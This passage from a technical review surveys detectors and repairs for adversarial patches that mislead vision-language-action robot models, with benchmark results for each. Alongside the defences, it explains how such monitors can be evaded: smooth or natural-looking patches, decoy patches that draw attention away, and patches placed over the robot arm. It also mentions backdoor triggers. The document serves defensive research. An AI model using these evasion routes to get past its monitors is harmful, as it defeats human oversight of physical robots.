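Here $F_{ik}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $k$. Patches and random noise both give large values. AntiStyler changes the image to make its texture less like random noise while keeping its content the same. The pixels with the largest changes probably belong to a patch. AntiStyler uses spatial filters to remove small isolated areas from this set, then masks what is left.

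Yankelev and colleagues tested AntiStyler on COCO photographs with Faster R-CNN, a program that finds objects. They report mean average precision, which is higher when the program finds the right objects in the right places. Three kinds of patch had reduced this score to between 16.6 and 23.0 per cent, and AntiStyler raised it to between 32.5 and 38.3 per cent. The score on clean images stayed within half a point of the original. Processing an image took 93 milliseconds with AntiStyler, 43 without a defence, 714 with LGS and about 55,000 with PAD. On similar hardware, the extra 50 milliseconds would slow OpenVLA from six actions per second to between four and five.

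The method needs no training, but Yankelev and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset, using attacked images for at least two of them. Its results also depend on the patch. On Faster R-CNN, it raised average precision from 17.6 to 94.9 per cent against one noisy patch, but only from 53.1 to 57.3 per cent against one natural-looking patch. On DETR, an attention-based object detector, it made results about 5 points worse against two of the natural-looking patches. On clean images, it mistakenly masked mostly plants and brightly coloured fabrics. This did not worsen DETR's results on those images, but it would matter to a robot folding a patterned cloth.

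### Simplifying the image

Another way to expose an attack is to simplify the image and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce the number of colours in one copy of the image and smooth another. They run the model on the original and on both copies, and raise an alarm if the largest difference in its predictions exceeds a threshold $T$:

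$$\max_j\, d\big(f(x),\,f(s_j(x))\big)>T$$

In this formula, $s_j$ is a way of simplifying the image, $f$ is the model and $d$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The method is designed for faint noise, which simplification can remove. Suppose the correct value for one of a robot's movements is 0.20, but faint noise makes the model predict −0.60. If the simplified copy gives 0.18, the difference of 0.78 sets off the alarm. A patch that survives simplification might give −0.60 on the original and −0.55 on the copy. The difference is then only 0.05, so the detector misses the attack even though both predictions are wrong. The method also runs the model three times per frame, which would slow OpenVLA to about two actions per second unless the runs were in parallel.

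Operators can also simplify every image and use only the result, without comparing predictions. This is blind preprocessing, and it gives no alarm. Wang and colleagues tried four versions on OpenVLA:

| Method | Range of settings |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality from 50 down to 10 |
| Fewer colour levels | From 6 down to 3 bits per channel |
| Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | Squares 3 to 9 pixels wide |
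| Random Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.1 |

They measured failure rates on clean and attacked images and concluded that their patches could escape most of the defences, probably because the patterns were coarse enough to survive the processing. A median blur 9 pixels wide removes fine speckles but leaves broad shapes in a 50-pixel patch. Reducing a channel to 3 bits still leaves eight levels, enough for strong contrasts between colours. Stronger settings would damage more of the patch, but also more of what the robot needs to see, such as the edge of a bowl.

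### Natural-looking patches and the choice of method

Zheng and colleagues compared nine methods for finding and removing patches on the same images, using 11 programs that detect people. The table shows average precision for five of the methods against patches meant to hide a person. The last column gives each method's worst result across all combinations of patch and program.

| Method | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
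|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7 | – |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

LGS did better than Jedi here, whereas Tarchoun and colleagues found Jedi better in most of their tests. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) introduced NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions that do not look like normal image data. NutNet came first in this comparison but did poorly in the tests of Yankelev and colleagues. When they used it with Faster R-CNN, average precision fell on clean images by about as much as it rose on attacked ones. A good result on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform on another, and images from robot cameras differ from both sets tested.

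The method that best restores predictions may not be the best at detecting patches. NAPGuard, a network trained to recognise patches, located them most accurately, while NutNet was only average. An operator who wants to stop the robot when a patch appears should care more about locating patches accurately than about restoring predictions.

Natural-looking patches were difficult for nearly all the methods. Against one type, average precision was 73.5 per cent without a defence. PAD raised it by about 10 points and NutNet by 7, while two other methods left it unchanged or lowered it. Without a defence, this type did much less harm than the noisy patches, which reduced average precision to between 34 and 44 per cent.

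Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differed more widely from other patches in their overall appearance, as measured by an image-recognition network, so a detector trained on noisy patches had no similar examples in its training data. They found little difference in fine detail between noisy and natural-looking patches, although researchers had assumed that the natural-looking ones escape detection because they contain less of it. Retraining three of the methods on a more varied collection raised average precision by about 15 points, but one of the three still reached only 22 per cent against a type of patch that was not in the collection.

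## Detectors that examine the model's internal features

A patch can mislead the robot only by changing the vectors that the model computes from the image, however ordinary the patch looks. A detector can therefore check those vectors, in the encoder or in later layers. The operator needs access to the vectors, which is easy with downloaded weights but usually impossible if the model runs on another company's servers. Most of these detectors add little computation, because the model has already computed the vectors.

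### Distance from normal features

One approach is to store the features of clean frames and measure how far each new frame is from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) introduced a widely used version, Deep kNN, to recognise unfamiliar images rather than attacks. It takes the feature vector $\phi(x)$ from the network's next-to-last layer, scales it to length 1, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest clean vector $z_{(k)}$:

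$$s(x)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2,\qquad z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

If it used the closest vector instead, a single odd frame in the clean set could make similar frames look normal.

To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every clean vector and sorts the results. With 1,000 clean frames and a target of 1 per cent false positives, the threshold is the 990th smallest distance. Consecutive frames in a robot recording are nearly identical, so if a frame's neighbours come from the same recording, the distances are tiny, the threshold ends up too low, and new runs set off false alarms. The operator can avoid this by comparing each frame only with frames from other recordings.

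Deep kNN needs no examples of patches and takes little time. Comparing one vector of 1,000 numbers with 10,000 stored vectors takes about 10 million multiplications, which is negligible next to running OpenVLA.

However, a small patch may barely change a single vector that represents the whole image. If the vector is the average of 256 visual tokens and a patch shifts 20 of them by 1 unit in the same direction, the average moves by only 0.08 units. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead scores each location separately, using its average distance to the $k$ nearest clean features. This produces a map of where the unfamiliar features are, but requires one comparison per location.

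The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored vectors with two summaries, the mean $\mu$ of the clean features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

$$D(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A shift counts for more in a direction where clean features hardly vary. A shift of 1 unit adds 0.25 to the distance in a direction where their standard deviation is 2, and 100 where it is 0.1. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits one mean per class in each layer, takes the distance to the closest class, and combines the layers with a small trained classifier. A VLA has no classes, so an operator would have to group the features another way, such as by task or by whether a square shows the robot.

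The formula works best if the clean features form a single cluster, which they may not. Suppose one feature is always close to −1 or +1 in clean frames, depending on the task, and its mean is 0. An attacked frame with a value of 0 then gets the lowest possible score, although no clean frame has a value near 0. Deep kNN would give that frame a higher score because it measures the distance to the nearest clean frames instead of to the mean.

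Both methods will probably miss a patch that produces features similar to those in clean frames. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports that Deep kNN's average AUROC on OpenVLA was at least 0.94 against each optimised patch but only 0.78 against a picture of a second robot arm. Every clean frame already shows an arm, so a second one adds few unfamiliar features.

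A recent method scores each token against what is normal for its position. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, use a softmax to turn a token into a probability distribution $p$, and compare it with the average distribution $q$ at the same position in clean images:

$$s=\sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)}$$

$H$ is the entropy, and the score is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are equal. The method then scrambles the two to eight highest-scoring tokens. On photographs, this kept two vision transformers, one of them DINOv2, within 2 to 3 per cent of their clean accuracy under four attacks.

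STRAP-ViT computes the score before the first attention layer, when each token still depends only on the pixels in its own square. It therefore probably shares many weaknesses of pixel checks, such as missing smooth patterns. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the scrambled tokens have to cover about half the patch. A patch filling 5 per cent of OpenVLA's image touches 16 to 25 squares, so scrambling eight tokens would barely be enough.

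### Concentrated attention

Many patches work by drawing attention away from the rest of the image, and a detector can measure this. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, then a simple score for square $j$ is the average weight it receives from all $N$ tokens:

$$a_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij}$$

The scores average $1/N$, so a square that receives 30 per cent stands out clearly.

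The best-known detector of this kind is ARMOR, from *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which found that adversarial patches become active in only a few layers. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) explain in *ViTGuard* that ARMOR looks in these layers, typically the middle ones, for squares with unusually high attention and masks them in the input. An operator needs only clean frames to learn how much attention is normal. Liu and colleagues report that ARMOR detected more than 95 per cent of patches, but they studied attacks that work through attention, which is what ARMOR measures.

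A patch can also do harm without attracting much attention, by changing the values that other tokens copy. A token with an attention weight of 5 per cent and a value changed by 20 units shifts the output as much as one with a weight of 50 per cent and a change of 2 units. The normalisation steps in a transformer limit this trade-off but do not remove it. On $\pi_0$, ARMOR did no better than guessing against EDPA and UPA-RFAS, although these patches also did the least harm to that model. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) shows that a second patch can draw high attention away from the harmful one.

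Sun and colleagues propose a detector, ViTGuard, that does not depend on high attention. It hides random squares of the image and fills them in from the rest, using a network trained only on clean images. It then runs the classifier on the original and the filled-in image, and raises an alarm if the attention maps, or the vectors that the classifier uses for its decision, differ too much. On three sets of small photographs, the better of these two checks had an AUROC close to 1.

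A robot would need an extra network and a second pass through the encoder for every frame. Small objects could also cause false alarms. If the hidden squares cover a bottle cap, the network will probably fill in bare table, because the rest of the image contains no sign of the cap.

A transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, which normally attend to different parts of the image. *DetectViT* (2026) raises an alarm when the heads' attention patterns are too similar. It targets backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger controls it. For three attacks with patch-shaped triggers, all the heads focused on the trigger, and this signal alone gave near-perfect detection. The result may not carry over to adversarial patches, because a normal model may react to a patch less uniformly than a backdoored model reacts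 to its trigger.

### Activation patterns in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, an older design still common in programs that find objects, have no attention weights to inspect, so some patch detectors for them look for dense groups of strongly active positions in an early layer. Deciding how active a position must be to count is difficult because the best threshold depends on the model and the images. An attacker who knows the threshold can also adjust the patch so that the image looks normal at that setting.

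*SpaNN* avoids this choice by using many thresholds. It adds up the outputs of the network's first layer at each position, which gives a single map $M$. For each threshold $\beta$ from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, it marks the positions where

$$M_{ij}\ge\beta\cdot\max(M)$$

DBSCAN then groups adjacent marked positions into clusters. For each threshold, SpaNN records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. As the threshold rises, these four numbers change differently in clean and attacked images. A small neural network takes the 80 numbers from all the thresholds and outputs a score.

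Training this network requires a small number of clean and attacked images. For ImageNet, the researchers used 2 per cent of a set of 50,000. They also tried a version that trains on clean images only, with random numbers in place of attacked examples. With 20 thresholds, this version was 93.8 per cent accurate against single patches on ImageNet, compared with 96.6 per cent for the standard version. On Pascal VOC, it was 84.2 per cent accurate, compared with 95.7 per cent.

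In the main tests, SpaNN classified at least 86.13 per cent of images correctly when it protected an object detector and at least 96.64 per cent when it protected an image classifier. These figures cover several datasets and one to four patches, and include only attacks that changed the model's output. The object-detection tests used a natural-looking patch that was not in the training data. In the hardest of these tests, the next-best method reached 80.5 per cent and NAPGuard 56.7, although NAPGuard located patches best in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues.

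The accuracy figures combine missed patches with false alarms. If SpaNN made mistakes equally often on clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 96.64 per cent would mean a false alarm about every five seconds at OpenVLA's speed.

A robot that runs a separate convolutional object detector could use SpaNN directly, but VLAs with transformer encoders would need a different version. On an image 224 pixels wide, the first layer of the classifier in these tests gives a map of 112 by 112 positions, so a patch filling 5 per cent of the image covers more than 600 of them. In OpenVLA's 16 by 16 grid, the same patch covers about 13, leaving far fewer positions to cluster. An operator could still apply many thresholds to a map of attention or of distances from normal features. SpaNN probably has the most trouble with patches that barely activate the first layer, such as smooth patterns with little contrast.

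### Trained probes

If an operator has examples of attacked frames, a detector can learn which changes in the features indicate a patch. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in a feature vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This takes one multiplication per feature, so it adds almost no computation. But if a new patch changes the features by $\Delta$, the total changes by $w^{\top}\Delta$, so a change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the probability, however large it is. Distance methods respond to changes in almost any direction, so they are more likely to detect unfamiliar patches.

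Horiba and colleagues built a probe for $\pi_{0.5}$ and used it to trigger a repair inside the model. The probe takes as input the average of the token vectors at layer 5 of the language model, a vector of 2,048 numbers. To train and check it, they ran 100 pairs of attempts on LIBERO's Long suite. The two attempts in each pair started from the same state, but one was clean and the other had a UADA patch that appeared three times for ten frames. They chose the threshold so that at most 2 per cent of clean frames in a separate set would raise an alarm.

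In the main evaluation of 500 attempts per setting, the probe detected 81.8 per cent of attacked frames when the patch appeared three times and 84.9 per cent when it appeared ten times. The false positive rates were 0.39 and 0.71 per cent respectively. However, Horiba and colleagues optimised only one UADA patch per model, so they tested the probe on the same patch they had trained it on. The results therefore show that the probe can recognise a known patch in new attempts, but not whether it would recognise a new patch.

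In tests with unoptimised patches, the probe flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 5.7 per cent of frames with a white patch and 2.2 per cent with a black one. It therefore seems to respond to noisy texture rather than to whether a patch is harmful or covers part of the image, and could well miss a smooth or natural-looking patch. A second probe, trained on a picture of a robot gripper, flagged 19.7 per cent of frames with random noise. It also flagged 9.45 per cent of clean frames, perhaps because the real gripper appears in them. Training on many kinds of patch might produce a more general probe, but Horiba and colleagues did not test this.

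### Damping the feature that follows the patch

For the repair, Horiba and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector from a few building blocks, called features. For $\pi_{0.5}$, it rebuilds the averaged token vector from at most 12 features at a time:

$$\bar h\approx\sum_j z_j d_j+\text{constant}$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction and $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. They trained the autoencoder on clean attempts only. In ten further attempts, one per task, they switched the patch on and off and selected the feature whose activity most consistently followed it. When the probe raises an alarm, the defence subtracts part of this feature from every token $r$:

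$$\tilde h_r=h_r-g\,\lambda\,z_{j^\star}d_{j^\star}$$

Here $j^\star$ is the selected feature, $g$ is 1 during an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the damping strength. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.2 and 0.3, so the defence weakens the feature without removing it. The table shows success rates for $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Patch | No defence (%) | Damping when the probe raises an alarm (%) | Constant damping (%) | Damping with perfect detection (%) |
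|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 | – |
| UADA, three appearances | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 | 52.2 |
| UADA, ten appearances | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 29.2 |
| UADA, always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Gripper picture, three appearances | 30.4 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Gripper picture, ten appearances | 4.4 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 31.8 |

With ten appearances of the UADA patch, the defence raised the success rate by 6.4 percentage points, slightly more than chance would usually produce with 500 attempts. The gain with three appearances was within the sampling error. On SmolVLA, success rose from 18.6 to 19.6 per cent with three appearances and from 6.2 to 7.6 per cent with ten, and both gains were also within the sampling error. SmolVLA's success rate without a patch fell from 41.4 to 36.6 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

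Better detection would not have helped much, because the main limitation was the repair. For the last column, Horiba and colleagues gave the defence the exact times when the patch was in view. With ten appearances of the UADA patch, the robot still succeeded in only 29.2 per cent of attempts, no better than with the probe and about 25 points below its clean rate. A patch probably changes many features at once, and weakening one of them does not restore the information about the scene that the model needs.

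Damping the selected feature constantly cut clean success by 19 points, so the feature also matters when no patch is present. Because the autoencoder learned its features from clean attempts, each one represents something that occurs in normal operation. Constant damping did more harm with three appearances of the UADA patch than with ten, probably because the researchers used a higher $\lambda$ for three.

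The repair worked much better against the picture of a gripper, which had its own probe. With ten appearances, the success rate rose by 29 points, and perfect detection again made no clear difference. Unlike a noisy patch, this picture may affect the model mainly through a few features related to the gripper, which would make the damage easier to undo.

The defence did not help when the patch stayed in view for the whole task, as a printed patch left on a table might. When the UADA patch was always visible, $\pi_{0.5}$ had a success rate of 9.0 per cent with the defence and 12.4 per cent without it.

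## Checking the image against the robot's body, plan and movement

Detectors that examine pixels or features use only the camera image, part of which the attacker controls. A detector can also compare the image with information that a patch cannot alter. The best source is proprioception, because the joint sensors give the arm's true position even when a patch has made it move to the wrong place.

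### Where the arm is and where its features appear

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* introduced visual-proprioceptive consistency (VPC), a detector that makes two estimates of where the arm is in the image and raises an alarm if they are too far apart.

The first estimate comes from the joint angles. VPC samples points on the surfaces of the wrist, palm and gripper in the manufacturer's 3D model. The joint angles determine where each point is in the room, and the camera's calibration determines where that point should appear in the image. Every square of the encoder's grid that contains at least one point belongs to the expected arm region.

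The second estimate comes from the visual tokens. Before deployment, VPC takes 1,000 clean frames per LIBERO suite and separates the tokens inside the expected arm region from those outside it. It computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each group. While the robot runs, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from each token $\mathbf{z}_k$ to both groups and subtracts one from the other:

$$R_k=D_{\text{background}}(\mathbf{z}_k)-D_{\text{robot}}(\mathbf{z}_k)$$

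A high $R_k$ means that the token resembles the arm more than the background. A softmax turns these values into weights $\pi_k$ that add up to one. The final score is a weighted distance between the arm-like tokens and the expected arm region $M$:

$$D_{PV}=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\min_{j\in M}\|\mathbf{p}_k-\mathbf{p}_j\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the centre of square $k$. Suppose the grid is 6 by 6, the arm should appear in two squares of the top row, and a patch lies near the bottom right corner. The table gives the weights for a clean and an attacked frame, with distances measured in squares.

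| Square | Squared distance to the nearest arm square | Weight, clean | Weight, patch in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 (arm) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Row 1, column 3 (arm) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Row 2, column 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Row 5, column 6 (patch) | 25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$ | $\sqrt{12.5}=3.54$ |

The same patch one square from the arm would score only 0.71, so patches close to the arm should be harder to detect. The study tested this by moving each patch to 50 positions. On OpenVLA, the effect was small. On three suites, the AUROC was at least 0.993 at every distance. On the Long suite, the AUROC for VLA-Hijack was 0.92 when the patch was one to three squares from the arm and 0.97 when it was seven or more squares away.

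The results do not cover patches that overlap the arm. Squares inside the expected region add nothing to the score, however strange their features are. Tae and Lee's patch lies over the gripper in the wrist camera's view, so VPC might miss it.

### Comparison with detectors that use only the image

The VPC study compared its method with five of the detectors described earlier. For each suite and attack, it used 280 clean and 280 attacked frames, seven from each of 40 episodes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four suites. Each range runs from the detector's worst result on any patch to its best. The second arm is the unoptimised picture from the study's earlier tests.

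| Detector | OpenVLA, seven patches | OpenVLA, second arm | $\pi_0$, three patches | $\pi_0$, second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | 0.942–0.994 | 0.781 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.713 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.903–0.932 | 0.533 | 0.566–0.995 | 0.621 |
| ARMOR | 0.829–0.959 | 0.509 | 0.439–0.921 | 0.477 |
| Jedi | 0.929–0.984 | 0.501 | 0.931–0.985 | 0.497 |
| LGS | 0.379–0.931 | 0.502 | 0.765–1.000 | 0.543 |
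| VPC | 0.990–0.999 | 0.974 | 0.986–0.998 | 0.950 |

VPC has a clear advantage on the picture of a second arm, where most of the other detectors perform close to chance. The picture has ordinary colours, edges and features, and only the arm's position is wrong. VPC's advantage is smaller on optimised patches. Deep kNN did slightly better than VPC against all three patches on $\pi_0$, but was less consistent on OpenVLA. In the hardest combination of suite and patch, Deep kNN had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.96 for VPC.

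LGS, which looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, had an AUROC below 0.5 for three of the patches on OpenVLA. For TMA, it was 0.379, so the attacked frame scored as more suspicious than the clean one in only 38 per cent of pairs. The study notes that patches made for OpenVLA look fairly smooth, and a smooth patch can lower the score by covering sharper detail in the background. Treating low scores as suspicious instead would not help, because the AUROC for VLA-Hijack would then fall from 0.931 to 0.069.

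Some of the figures for Jedi and LGS may be wrong. On OpenVLA, each of these detectors has the same results against UPA as against UPA-RFAS, both in the averages and in the worst suites. These are different attacks with similar names, and the other four detectors have different results for them. An error here would not affect VPC's figures.

An operator also has to choose a threshold without knowing what patch to expect. The study added random noise patches to clean training images and chose a threshold that flagged fewer than 5 per cent of them. With this threshold, recall averaged 97.8 per cent on OpenVLA and 93.8 per cent on $\pi_0$, with false positive rates of 1.7 and 0.9 per cent on clean frames. At OpenVLA's six frames per second, 1.7 per cent is about one false alarm every ten seconds.

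Changes in lighting and background did little harm to detection. The AUROC stayed above 0.9 for every attack and suite, even without refitting the detector. Moving the camera can also set off an alarm, because the calibration is then wrong. With the simulated camera rotated by 5 degrees, VPC separated the shifted frames from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. An alarm from VPC therefore does not prove that there is a patch, although an operator would also want to know about a bumped camera.

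### Masking the patch

When VPC raises an alarm, it also tries to find the squares responsible. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each pixel affects the score, averaging over 16 copies of the image with random noise added. The real arm affects the score too, so VPC leaves out the expected arm region and ranks the remaining squares.

VPC then blocks the squares from most to least suspicious. It blocks a square by setting its attention scores to minus infinity in every encoder layer, so that no token can copy anything from it. After each square, VPC recalculates $D_{PV}$, and it stops once the score is below the threshold or it has blocked a set number of squares.

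The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites, with 100 attempts per suite.

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence (%) | OpenVLA, VPC (%) | $\pi_0$, no defence (%) | $\pi_0$, VPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
| EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| Second arm | 4.0 | 60.3 | 45.3 | 83.0 |

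On OpenVLA, the success rate under the UMA, UADA, UPA and TMA attacks also recovered to 60–65 per cent. Horiba and colleagues gained only 6 points against UADA by damping one feature in the language model, though they used a different VLA. Blocking attention acts earlier, before the patch can influence the rest of the image.

The repair takes extra computation on every frame that raises an alarm. A patch that touches 25 squares could require 16 gradient calculations and about 25 more passes through the encoder. If the patch stays in view, the robot would slow down considerably unless it reused the mask from one frame to the next.

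The study also tested VPC on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, with the instruction to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. With VPC added, the attack was detected in all 20 trials and the robot succeeded in 16. With so few trials, the true success rate under attack with VPC could be between about 58 and 92 per cent, but the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study does not report how many clean trials raised a false alarm.

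### What VPC needs and what it can miss

VPC can be used without retraining or examples of patches, but it needs joint readings that the attacker cannot change, a 3D model of the arm, an accurately calibrated camera and access to the encoder's features.

The study acknowledges that VPC may miss a patch that changes how the model perceives an object but leaves the arm's features alone. It argues that such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the task and is therefore less likely to transfer. This argument is weaker for a factory robot that repeats one task all day, since an attacker can learn the task by watching. The textured objects of Chen and colleagues would be a good test of whether VPC misses such attacks, because the pattern is on the object the robot has to grasp. An attacker can also optimise a patch to keep VPC's score low, though in the study's tests this made the patch much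 less harmful.

### Using the arm's position to choose a repair

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also calculates where the arm should appear, but uses this to decide which part of the image to edit. It looks for squares of the image that attract attention steadily over time. The real arm does this too, so RECLAIM lowers the scores of squares where the arm should be and treats the highest-scoring remaining regions as suspicious.

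RECLAIM then tries nine kinds of edit on up to five regions, including grey fill, blur and filling in from the surroundings. It runs the VLA on each edited image and chooses the edit with the highest score. The score depends mainly on how much the edit reduces attention to the region, with a smaller bonus if the model's action prediction becomes more certain. If no edit passes RECLAIM's checks, it leaves the image unchanged. It repeats the search every 20 steps and stores the last few regions it edited.

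Under the UADA attack, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0 to 52.9 per cent over 240 simulated attempts. The pixel-based defence PAD raised it to 40.8 per cent, and the rate without an attack was 68.75 per cent. With RECLAIM, the success rate was about 54 per cent under EDPA and UPA-RFAS and 38 per cent under UPA. VPC restored more of the lost success in its own tests, but the two studies used different patch positions and starting states. On NORA, another VLA, RECLAIM raised the success rate under UADA only from 37.1 to 40.1 per cent.

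The arm's position contributed little to this result. Without it, success was 50.4 per cent, and the difference was well within the sampling error. RECLAIM's memory of earlier edits mattered far more. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, so that RECLAIM searched afresh at every step, success fell to 4.2 per cent.

RECLAIM also seems to harm long tasks. On the Long suite, it reduced clean success from 50 to 30 per cent over only 20 attempts, but success also fell by 25 points with each of two harmless patches, over 60 attempts each. RECLAIM takes an average of 549 milliseconds per step, up from 265 without it. Most of this time goes into the searches, which take nearly six seconds each. The delay doesn't affect a simulated task, but a real arm would have to pause every 20 steps.

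### Reading the robot's plan

Some VLAs write a short plan in words before they act, and a monitor can read it. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on DeepThinkVLA. They call their monitor a plan-action consistency probe, but it actually compares the plan with the user's instruction:

$$s=0.5\,S_{\text{object}}+0.2\,S_{\text{direction}}+0.15\,S_{\text{gripper}}+0.15\,S_{\text{form}}$$

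The first three terms measure whether the plan has the right object, direction of movement and gripper state. The last term measures whether the plan is well formed. A low total is suspicious.

The probe was very good at catching crude changes to the text, with an AUROC of 0.996 when the attacker replaced the object in the plan with a random one. It did little better than guessing when the attacker changed the image, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.69 for faint adversarial noise and 0.46 to 0.63 for random noise. The tests did not include patches.

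The probe has trouble with image attacks because the model writes the plan from the same image features that it uses to choose its actions, so an attack on the image affects both. The plan may also remain correct while the arm goes wrong. If the instruction and the plan both mention the tomato sauce, the probe detects nothing unusual, even if the gripper closes on empty air. The average score on clean frames was 0.867, and none of the image attacks changed it by more than 0.022. A patch enters through the same image, so the probe would probably have the same difficulty.

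Trinh and colleagues also combined the probe with a measure of how unusual each action was for its task. Under strong adversarial noise, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 49.8 per cent of attempts without a monitor and in 42.2 per cent with a monitor that weighted the two signals equally. However, they counted every flagged attempt as a failure, so a monitor could only lower the success rate. The result therefore shows how often the monitor interrupts attempts that would have succeeded, but not whether an alarm would be useful if it were followed by a repair or by help from a person.

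*Do What You Say* (2025) checks whether a candidate sequence of actions leads to the subgoal in the robot's plan. The check is meant to correct ordinary mismatches between plan and actions. It might also catch a patch that disturbs only the actions, but it would not catch one that corrupts the plan, because the actions would still match the corrupted plan.

### Failure detectors

A failure detector checks for signs that a robot is about to fail, whatever the cause. Most were built for unfamiliar scenes and ordinary mistakes, but a patch that disrupts the robot's movement could also trigger them.

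Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, check whether the robot keeps changing its mind about where to move. A VLA that outputs chunks of actions usually carries out only the first part of each chunk before it computes a new one. If a chunk has $H$ actions and the robot carries out $R$ of them, the remaining $H-R$ cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. The score measures how far the two predictions differ:

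$$s^t=\frac{1}{D(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\big|a^{t-1}_{R+i,d}-a^{t}_{i,d}\big|$$

$D$ is the number of position coordinates, and $v_d$ is the range of movement in the new chunk along coordinate $d$. Suppose the old chunk put the hand at 10, 11 and 12 cm along one axis, and the new chunk puts it at 10, 9 and 8 cm. The average difference and the range of movement are both 2 cm, so the score is 1. Robots sometimes change course for good reasons, so the method smooths the score over time and responds only to persistent disagreement.

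VLA-FAIL combines this score with a Mahalanobis distance on the model's last-layer features and raises an alarm if either is too high. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with added disturbances, but their main tests did not involve patches. They note that it can miss failures in which the features and actions stay consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops. The arm stopped in this way under the patch from *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The overlap check could also miss a patch that pushes every chunk steadily in the same direction, and it does not work on the original OpenVLA, because that model predicts one action at a time.

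Other failure detectors use different evidence. *SAFE* (2025) learns from a VLA's internal features during successful and failed attempts, and works with both OpenVLA and $\pi_0$. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) monitors whether the robot's state and the motion of objects fit the task, and was tested on three common robot anomalies. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether images and actions stay consistent over time, under disturbances to the images, the timing and the actions. RC-NF could complement VPC because it follows objects as well as the robot. But Seligmann and colleagues note that it relies on a separate vision system to do so, and a patch might mislead that system too.

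The closest test of failure detectors against patches comes from research on backdoors. *TMT* (2026) tried several detectors on a version of OpenVLA-OFT that an attacker had trained to fail whenever a white patch appeared. In one test, it trained the detectors on clean attempts at three tasks and then used them to monitor seven others. In the other, it trained them on clean attempts at all the tasks. The table gives the share of attempts with at least one alarm.

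| Detector | Three tasks: attacked (%) | Three tasks: clean (%) | All tasks: attacked (%) | All tasks: clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, robot state only | 1.4 | 8.6 | 99.2 | 3.4 |
| ReDiffuser | 100 | 4.0 | 100 | 3.6 |
| LogpZO | 0 | 2.9 | 100 | 8.8 |
| FIPER | 0 | 1.7 | 30.4 | 5.0 |

RND is the most relevant method here because it used only the robot's state as input, without the camera image. It learns to predict the output of a fixed random network on clean data, and its errors grow when the data are unfamiliar. It detected nearly all the attacked attempts when trained on clean examples of every task, but when trained on only three tasks, it detected almost none of the attacks on the others, probably because normal movements in a new task also look unfamiliar.

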